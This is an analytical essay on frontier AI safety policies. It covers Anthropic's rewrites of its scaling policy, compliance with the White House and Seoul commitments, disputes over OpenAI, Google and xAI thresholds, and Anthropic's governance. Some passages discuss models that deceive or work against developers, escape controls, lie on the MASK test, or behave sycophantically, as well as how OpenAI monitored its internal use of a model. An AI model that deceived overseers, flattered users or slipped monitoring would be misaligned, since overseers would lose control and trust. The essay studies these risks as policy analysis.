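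Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Version 3.1, released five weeks later, added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. But others can't rely on that freedom as they could on a promise to pause.

Version 3.0 also introduced two new kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, safeguards and research. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments" but will grade its own progress towards them, and will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. By April 2026 it had reached two of its goals, including the launch of its unconventional security projects. A harder goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards)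 at least as effective as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place, and whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Certain cases require outside review. If Anthropic proceeds largely because others would create the danger anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, and both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Under version 2.2, the board could have lowered the safeguards for the same reason after only consulting the Trust.

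### The reasons for the rewrite

In the post announcing version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time they ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. RAND, a policy research institute, had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

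These reasons rest on a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if one of them pauses, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a pause by one developer reduces the danger depends on how much its safety research helps its rivals. In a hypothetical case, five developers each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, 10 in all. Four of them use the fifth's safety research, and each would add 0.4 points more without it. If the fifth developer pauses and its research stops, the total falls by 2 and rises by 1.6, to 9.6. If its research is worth 0.6 points to each rival, the total rises to 10.4. Nobody can measure a company's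 influence on its rivals finely enough to tell these cases apart, and the company has an obvious motive to overestimate it. The length of the pause also matters, because a developer that stops for two months keeps most of its influence.

The example leaves out how a pause might affect what rivals do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that examples are powerful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, after which those companies become much more interested in the practice. If that influence is as strong as he believes, rivals might also copy a pause. They might not, because a rival can copy a testing method for a few million dollars but could lose its place in the market by pausing. But if Anthropic counts its influence over rivals as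 a reason to keep going, it must also include that influence when estimating the effect of stopping.

Conditional promises are a sensible answer to a collective action problem. A company that won't stop alone can promise to stop if the others do. This works only if the companies' conditions are compatible and someone can check whether they have been met. If each developer promises to adopt strong safeguards once all the others have, they can all keep their promises indefinitely without any of them adopting the safeguards.

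Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a post. Besides arguing that one firm's pause may not lower total risk, he pointed out that hard thresholds create pressure to declare that a model hasn't reached them. Anthropic's own record shows signs of this difficulty. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a capability that would have triggered further requirements. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The people making such an assessment know that a positive answer would impose further requirements on their employer. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so it did some of what a positive answer would have required.

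A company could relieve that pressure by reducing the consequences when a model crosses a threshold, or by keeping the consequences and letting someone outside the company decide whether the model has crossed it. Karnofsky's point about pressure supports either remedy. The case for choosing the first depends on the collective action argument.

### What outsiders had relied on

The case against the rewrite is that people had made decisions based on the pause commitment, with Anthropic's encouragement. Anthropic's submission to the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. The policy's 2023 text described the ASL-3 promises as "difficult, binding constraints". Amodei reports that many recruits joined because of a practice the company was known for. He doesn't name the pause commitment, but it was among the best-known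 parts of Anthropic's approach to safety. An employee who turned down another job, or an official who thought legislation could wait, can't undo that decision.

Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and followed its stated procedure for changing it. So the rewrite wasn't a breach. But in version 1.0, published in 2023, Anthropic wrote that most changes would be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test, and the only substantial loosening it foresaw was for an emergency. Even a careful reader of that version would have been surprised in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the central promise without an emergency and, by its own account, before the situation it feared had come about.

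In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, research staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI gave the rewrite a mixed review. They welcomed the Roadmap and the Risk Reports as gains in transparency, although both still depend largely on what the company reports about itself. They thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice, but they worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. The third-party review from July 2026 did find leading companies retreating from some safety protocols, though that doesn't show they were following Anthropic.

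### Is an honest amendment better than a promise nobody would keep?

If Anthropic would never have paused, the old text misled everyone who believed it, and removing it helped them. Legislators who learn that a company won't stop on its own know that they must act if they want it to stop. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and ASL-5 largely undefined, so it could have taken the less honest course of keeping the sentence about pausing and defining the higher levels in a way that made compliance easy. Few readers would have noticed, and Anthropic would have faced much less criticism, but it rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

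The argument's weak point is its premise that nobody would keep the promise. Anthropic made that forecast about its own promise before the promise had been tested at the higher levels. A promise can also be worth having even if it might be broken. If there was a 30% chance that Anthropic would have paused at a dangerous moment because it had said it would, the rewrite gave up that chance. Staff who want to slow down also lost a commitment they could cite.

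Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows Anthropic's statements about this threshold through the documents for its share offering. In an earlier filing, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November 2026, it told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true.

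Anthropic's readiness to announce this fits Karnofsky's argument, since a company finds it easier to admit crossing a line when crossing it has fewer consequences. The legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing could also explain it, as could scrutiny from outside evaluators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

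Under version 2.2, a comparable acceleration of AI research would have required at least security against theft by states. Under version 3.4, it required no pause unless one of the two competitor scenarios applied. Yet *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Defenders of the rewrite can point out that Anthropic held back without a promise requiring it to, though critics can answer that holding back alone was evidently possible.

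Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public, which costs revenue but lets internal research continue. Version 1.0 of its safety policy also covered pauses in training. In the essay that announced the pause, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He hoped to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. Two days after the essay, the policy was still version 3.4, so Anthropic could resume releases whenever it chose without amending it.

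### Competitor clauses at other companies

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made their safeguards depend on their rivals. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Anthropic made a similar division a year later.

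In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk, but reserved that level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. If a rival's model already gave the same help, Meta's would arguably not be unique, and the promise might not apply.

These clauses differ in how easily an outsider could tell whether a company had used them properly. OpenAI's applied only if a rival released a system, which outsiders could see, although OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. Anthropic's 2025 clause could also apply when a rival was on track to pass a threshold, which is a forecast about another company's unreleased work. Under version 3.0, Anthropic doesn't need to invoke a clause, because it has no duty to delay without evidence about its rivals. OpenAI's condition that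 it stay more protective than the rival also limits how far companies can lower their standards in response to one another. Without it, one careless developer could give a second a reason to lower its standards, and the two together could give a third a reason to do the same.

### Correcting a bad rule and escaping a costly one

Companies describe nearly every amendment to their safety policies as an improvement, and many are. A useful test is whether the company would still want the change if the old rule were no burden to follow. A rule that fails at its purpose would still need correcting. But if the company would then keep the rule, the change is relieving it of a burden, and others should ask what protection they lose.

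Several of Anthropic's changes pass the test. Version 1.0 included a safety margin, under which evaluations were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of danger. Anthropic found that nobody could estimate such a margin with confidence, and in October 2024 it replaced the number with a more general requirement. It could not have kept the old rule by spending more money. Version 3.0 defined the AI research threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate at which AI improves. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the rate at which AI improves.

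Other changes saved effort. Anthropic used to test its models every three months, and after finishing one round three days late it lengthened the interval to six. Its only reason to test less often was that testing takes staff time. The change may still have been right, because the same staff could now run fewer and better tests. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must protect against. It argued that the main danger was misuse by a great many users, and that the few employees able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. That may be a good reason to think the protection wasn't worth the effort, but Anthropic made this judgement itself, just when it would have had to provide the protection.

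A change to a definition can be the hardest to classify. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, changed the AI research threshold again. Under version 3.1 (2026), part of the threshold was met if progress was twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Suppose that models used to improve ninefold a year but would now improve only threefold without AI's help, because other sources of progress are running out. If AI brings the figure back to ninefold, it has doubled the rate of progress, since two years at threefold make ninefold. That part of the threshold is then met under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic also replaced a condition that the trend "could lead" to further acceleration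 with a condition that it "seems likely to lead" to it.

Both edits make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace of progress isn't evidence of that. This explanation is reasonable. Four months later, the company announced that it had met the stricter threshold, which makes it less likely that it had raised the threshold to avoid meeting it.

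The test is inconclusive for the pause commitment itself. If Anthropic could pause without losing its lead or influence, its argument that a pause harms the public would no longer hold, because that argument depends on the company's loss. In a case like this, examining the company's reasons more closely won't settle the matter, so the procedure for making the change becomes more important.

### Amendment rules that would help

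A company could apply stricter rules immediately and looser ones only after a notice period. Anthropic can now publish an amendment on the day it takes effect, so a model that its policy blocks could be allowed later the same day. With 90 days' notice, version 3.0 would have taken effect on 25 May 2026. Notice gives staff, customers and legislators time to object, and reduces how much sooner a company can release a model by loosening a rule. If a company needs 120 days to build a missing safeguard and must obey the old rule for 90 of them, dropping the safeguard brings the release forward by only 30 days. Delaying a correction does little harm unless the old rule is causing harm. In those cases, a company could use a temporary exemption that expires unless an outside body confirms it.

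The company could also judge any model already in training or testing by the rules in force when that work began. This would address the worst-timed changes, those a company makes to a test after finding that a particular model fails it. It would have little effect on corrections meant for future models.

Published reasons help most when readers can compare the texts. In May 2026 Anthropic's policy page offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, all fairly small updates, but none for version 3.0. The policy's change log has only two sentences on version 3.0, one of which directs the reader to the announcement. A better rule would require the company to list each requirement it had removed or weakened, its evidence for doing so, and any existing model that would have failed the old requirement but passes the new one. The company would find that last item awkward to write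 if it had made the change to escape a requirement rather than to correct a mistake.

Consent from an independent outsider who understands the subject would be the most reliable way to separate the two. Anthropic must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about amendments but doesn't need its agreement. The Trust must already approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on what rivals are doing, and since April 2026 it has also approved the choice of outside reviewers. Requiring its consent for amendments that loosen the policy would be a modest further step. Someone other than the company would also have to decide which amendments count as loosening, since Anthropic described the July change to its threshold as a revision in light of "further issues that have come up in discussion".

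Rules that make a promise hard to withdraw will also lead companies to promise less or write more vaguely. Anthropic might never have published its 2023 pause commitment under a strict amendment rule. Any promise it made instead would have been weaker, but would have given readers a more accurate idea of what the company would do.

The rules must also cover how they can be changed. In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to publish amendments before they took effect. Version 3.0 changed this to "prior to or on" the effective date. The board that approved the rest of the rewrite also approved this shorter notice.

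## How often unenforced promises have been kept

Anthropic has revised its safety policy so often that checking whether the company kept it requires specifying a version. The eight promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 are easier to check because their text hasn't changed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, an August 2025 study, scored all sixteen companies that signed them. On average, a company had publicly documented 53% of the steps the researchers looked for.

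### The White House promises

The sixteen companies are the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 indicators. For the protection of model weights, for example, they looked for secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. For each indicator, a company got one point if its public documents showed that it had taken the step, and zero otherwise.

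The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator for whether the company had shown that it kept its word. They agreed on 363 pairs, about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The researchers name the vague wording of the commitments as a main reason for the disagreements.

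OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). No other company scored above 53%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table gives the average for each commitment.

| Commitment | Average | Detail |
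|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Fourteen companies scored 100% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All sixteen described capabilities; five published safety evaluations |
| Study harms to society | 55% | Two showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All sixteen joined a forum; two shared non-public information with the government |
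| Red-team models | 35% | Two covered every danger on the list |
| Apply AI to society's greatest problems | 35% | None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 23% | Four documented limits on staff access |

The top result is inflated because half of the companies received the points despite making no models that produce sound or images. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Leaving this commitment out lowers the overall average from 53% to 47%.

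The lowest average, for weight protection, is uncertain for a different reason. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives it as 17% in its summary, while the published results show 22.9%, though weight protection ranks last with either figure. The difference is exactly one company's score. Palantir is credited with all three indicators in the detailed scores, but the text lists it among the companies with none.

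A company may have scored zero only because it didn't disclose what it does. Twelve of the sixteen companies got no point for limiting staff access to model weights. One was Anthropic, which had published a security standard meant to prevent theft of its weights and so probably doesn't let every employee copy them. Companies also have a fair reason not to describe their defences in detail, and some of the sixteen do little model development, so they had few weights to protect.

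A company's failure to publish is clearer evidence of a broken promise under the commitment on public reporting, because that is the only commitment in which the companies promised to publish anything. All sixteen publicly described what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only five published safety evaluations. Some of the other eleven may have had no model powerful enough for the commitment to cover, but that is unlikely to explain why Microsoft published none.

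A high score doesn't prove good conduct either. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI scored 100% for red-teaming on documents from before 2025, and four months later it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o without testing it for sycophancy.

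### The frameworks promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Four more joined later. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of the twenty that had done so by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

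The newest count is the same. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, presented in June, that eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). They rely on METR's tally, so they may have missed a framework published in 2026. The other five are Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, IBM and Samsung. METR notes in its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that IBM has summarised its existing practices and that Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Accepting both, which would be generous, would raise the number of signatories with frameworks from twelve to fourteen.

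Several companies were late or did only part of what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported days after the deadline that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept their promises. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, though Meta had published a framework that month and xAI had published a draft. An earlier version of METR's list includes the same twelve companies and shows OpenAI's framework as it was before April 2025. It seems that almost every company that was going to publish did so within about two months of the deadline, and that the other eight then felt little pressure to follow.

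A framework can also leave out the risk thresholds and the pause commitment that Seoul required. METR checked the twelve frameworks for thresholds based on a model's capabilities, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. Only six contained all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR's criteria don't exactly match the Seoul text, since a company could define its thresholds by something other than capabilities. By this measure, though, six of the twenty signatories had put the central promise into their own policies. Anthropic withdrew its general pause commitment two months after METR's count.

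### GPT-5.3-Codex and its misalignment safeguards

It is harder to tell whether a company follows its safety framework than whether it has one. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases in which the Midas Project believes companies did not follow theirs. The group campaigns for stricter rules, so its account needs checking. OpenAI's own documents confirm most of the facts in the case about OpenAI.

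OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's cybersecurity capability as High if, for example, the model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its requirements for such a model include strong safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These are protections in case the model deceives or works against its developers while they use it inside the company.

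In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High for cybersecurity. The system card *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report released with the model, describes how OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not check actions before they took effect. OpenAI wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, but it disputed that this standard applied.

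OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The framework gives that reading some support. It describes the risks next to the required safeguards, and the only risk that comes from the model escaping OpenAI's controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But OpenAI also wrote conditions into the list of safeguards, requiring protections against misuse for external deployment and protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. It could have added a condition about autonomy there but did not. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, read the text as the critics later did,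 but with the word "probably". It was published ten months before anyone had a stake in the answer. The critics' reading is the more natural one, though the text is less clear than they suggest.

Even under OpenAI's own interpretation, the company needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, including a general benchmark of computer tasks, and on its experts' judgement. The system card contains evidence for and against such autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, but Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a multi-stage attack benchmark.

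OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but treated it as lacking autonomy even though it could not rule out autonomy with any confidence either. The cautious assumption about cybersecurity led to safeguards for customers' use, which OpenAI had spent months preparing, while the same assumption about autonomy would have required safeguards that it didn't have.

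The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). California's attorney general, who can act when a developer violates its own framework, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By that summer, experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards (Fortune, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*).

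### Google's Deep Think update

Google's framework, as quoted by Gallagher, commits the company to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gap may come from the extra reasoning time rather than a better model, but the increase still seems material.

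The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. By Gallagher's account, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out "additional safety evaluations" that confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that for seven days people used a leading model whose evaluations Google had not published.

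That inference is plausible, but the release dates alone don't prove it, because Google could have finished two separate projects in the same month. The quoted promise was to evaluate the model, and it set no deadline for publishing the results. If Google's second answer is accurate and the tests came before the launch, the company may have kept its promise without outsiders being able to tell. Its first answer is harder to defend, because a company that had just run new evaluations had no need to rely on the old ones. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know which model was running on 12 February and when the tests took place, and Google holds that information.

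### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI made a much more exact promise. Its first framework, in February 2025, was largely placeholders, and it published a fuller version that August, six months after the Seoul deadline. According to Gallagher, the new version ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie when a prompt gives them a reason to. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had scored 71.9%.

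xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as a coding agent than as a chatbot, since an agent acts on computer systems as well as answering questions. There is something to be said for xAI's view that a test of lying in conversation measures little about code. If so, xAI could have said in its framework that the threshold covered only chat models, and it had finished writing that framework a week earlier.

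The text may have given xAI another way to avoid its commitment. Its introduction, which METR reproduces, refers to the framework's thresholds and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize". A lawyer could argue that this wording doesn't commit xAI to using them, though few readers would expect the word "may" on the first page to make a threshold as specific as 50% optional.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it falls within the limit only if it is the rate of lying. A score so close to the limit could mean that xAI trained the model until it passed, which is partly what a threshold is for. It could also mean that xAI trained for this particular test, and the model might then be no more honest elsewhere. Either way, a limit that allows a model to lie 49% of the time asks for very little.

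### Which promises companies keep

Companies have the best record on promises that required little of them or helped their business. All sixteen White House signatories described what their models could do, and fifteen listed unsuitable uses, which also protects a company when a customer complains. All sixteen joined a forum for sharing information, in each case the same government-run consortium, but only two could show that they had given the government information that wasn't already public.

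Companies don't always keep promises that are cheap to keep. Half of the signatories scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although extending an existing bounty scheme to AI systems costs little and such schemes work better when people know about them. Neglect is a more likely explanation than a deliberate choice, because the promise had no deadline and nobody asked the companies for a report.

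When a promise is vague, its score depends heavily on the standard the scorer chooses. The researchers accepted a partnership as enough to meet the promise to protect children. For the promise to empower a trust and safety team, they required evidence that the company had identified such a team and given it adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. A stricter standard for the first promise and a looser one for the second could have reversed the results, and the 2023 text would have supported either choice.

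In all three disputes, a promise became burdensome just as a model was ready for release, and the company interpreted the promise as not applying rather than openly refusing to keep it or amending it first. Under these readings, OpenAI's safeguards were only for autonomous models, Google's old evaluations covered the new version, and xAI's limit was not for coding models. Reinterpreting a promise is easier than amending it, because it requires no notice period or board vote. It is also safer for the company than an open breach, because outsiders can't establish a violation while the meaning is in dispute. Precise wording makes reinterpretation harder, and xAI's explanation was the least convincing of the three largely because its promise contained a number.

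Companies do sometimes make large sacrifices. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks that summer. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It acted after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early evidence that its model Astra might have reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity.

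The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced a pause in much of the work on Astra, but training that met its new security rules continued, and it said only that Astra might be Critical. Perhaps the new rules were the safeguards the framework called for, in which case OpenAI kept an expensive promise. But it described the slowdown as part of an approach that went beyond the framework, and it may have acted more because of the incident than because of the promise.

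Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. The Midas Project looks for violations, and it cannot count the times a framework led a company to delay a model or add a safeguard without announcing it. Breaches can go unreported too. The public learned that OpenAI's internal monitoring fell short of its own standard because OpenAI said so in a system card, which a less candid company would not have done.

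It is also unclear how much the companies would have done without promising anything. Anthropic published its framework eight months before it promised at Seoul to have one. The researchers who scored the White House commitments suspect that the companies that signed in July 2023 did better mainly because the promises suited the way they already worked. They recommend that signatories report on their actions after six months, partly to show what they changed because of the commitment. The timing of the Seoul frameworks is the best sign that a promise changed something. Meta and xAI both published theirs in the month of the deadline, and xAI probably wouldn't have released a document full of placeholders without a deadline to meet.

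## Boards, safety officers and other internal governance

A company's internal governance determines who decides whether a safeguard or limit applies to a particular model, and who can overrule that decision. OpenAI, for example, decided that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the safeguards against misalignment, and xAI decided that a limit on lying didn't apply to a coding model. Internal governance includes the board and its committees, the officers in charge of safety, the channels through which staff report problems, and the ownership structure, which determines who chooses the board.

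### From a test result to a release

Suppose that three weeks before a launch, an evaluation team finds that a new model gives real help with attacks on power grids. The team usually can't stop the launch on its own. It reports to a safety officer or an internal committee, which compares the result with the company's safety framework and may recommend a safeguard or a delay. The chief executive then decides. A board safety committee may object, and the full board can overrule the chief executive or appoint a new one. By then, the team's sixty pages of results may have been cut to one paragraph in the board's papers, probably written by the executives who want to launch.

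Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they didn't need either body's consent. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and chief executive Sam Altman or a designated substitute makes the decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

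| Who | Power over a release | Who appoints and removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides jointly with the chief executive (version 2.2) | The company's leadership |
| Anthropic's chief executive | Decides jointly with the officer (version 2.2) | The board |
| Anthropic's board | Can overrule or replace the chief executive | The trust controls four of seven seats, the founders the other three |
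| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No direct power; can replace the directors it elects | The trustees elect their successors |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | The company's leadership |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides | The commercial company's board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | The foundation's board |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Review and approve plans for handling dangerous capabilities | Google's management |

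The people who examine the safety evidence first, and know it best, mostly work for the chief executive. Anthropic has partly avoided this problem by choosing co-founders as its safety officer. Sam McCandlish held the job until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over. A chief executive can't easily ignore a co-founder, but a co-founder also owns many shares and so has more to lose from a delay than an ordinary employee.

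It is also unclear when a decision must go to Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the company's share prospectus that a dangerous release must be referred to the board. A board can overrule any decision a chief executive makes, but only if it knows about the decision.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

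Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose most of the company's directors. The trust has five seats and, according to Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, is designed to insulate its trustees from financial interest in the company. It gained this power in stages. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It now elects and can remove four of seven.

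In its filing for the share offering, Anthropic denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions through the board. Anthropic must notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests that this notice is meant to let the trust's directors vote the action down.

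That only works if the trust fills its seats. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. His departure ended the trust's majority, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president. By loops' reading of the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the three chosen by shareholders on a risky release.

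For the offering, Anthropic created a single Class F share, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. An entity belonging to the seven co-founders holds the share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the share keeps this percentage however much stock the company issues and however much the founders give away. It lapses once the entity has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover of the board harder.

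These terms protect Anthropic from shareholders who would put revenue ahead of safeguards. Public investors hold at most 49.9% of the votes, and Amazon and Google, as business partners, hold mostly non-voting shares. But if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. A dispute among the founders over safety could therefore give investors the decisive vote on three board seats.

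Investors can also apply pressure without voting. Anthropic priced the offering at $83 a share (Anthropic 2026), which makes each founder's holding of about 240 million shares worth roughly $20 billion. If a long delay cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, so perhaps $400 million of that loss would be their own and the rest would fall on the causes they support. The main argument for giving the trustees power is that they would lose nothing if the share price fell.

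The trustees' power against united founders is doubtful. The offering also created Class E shares, which let employees other than the founders vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They can judge whether executives are answering questions properly, but they will need someone else's expertise to judge whether a model can automate AI research, and the most convenient source is Anthropic's staff.

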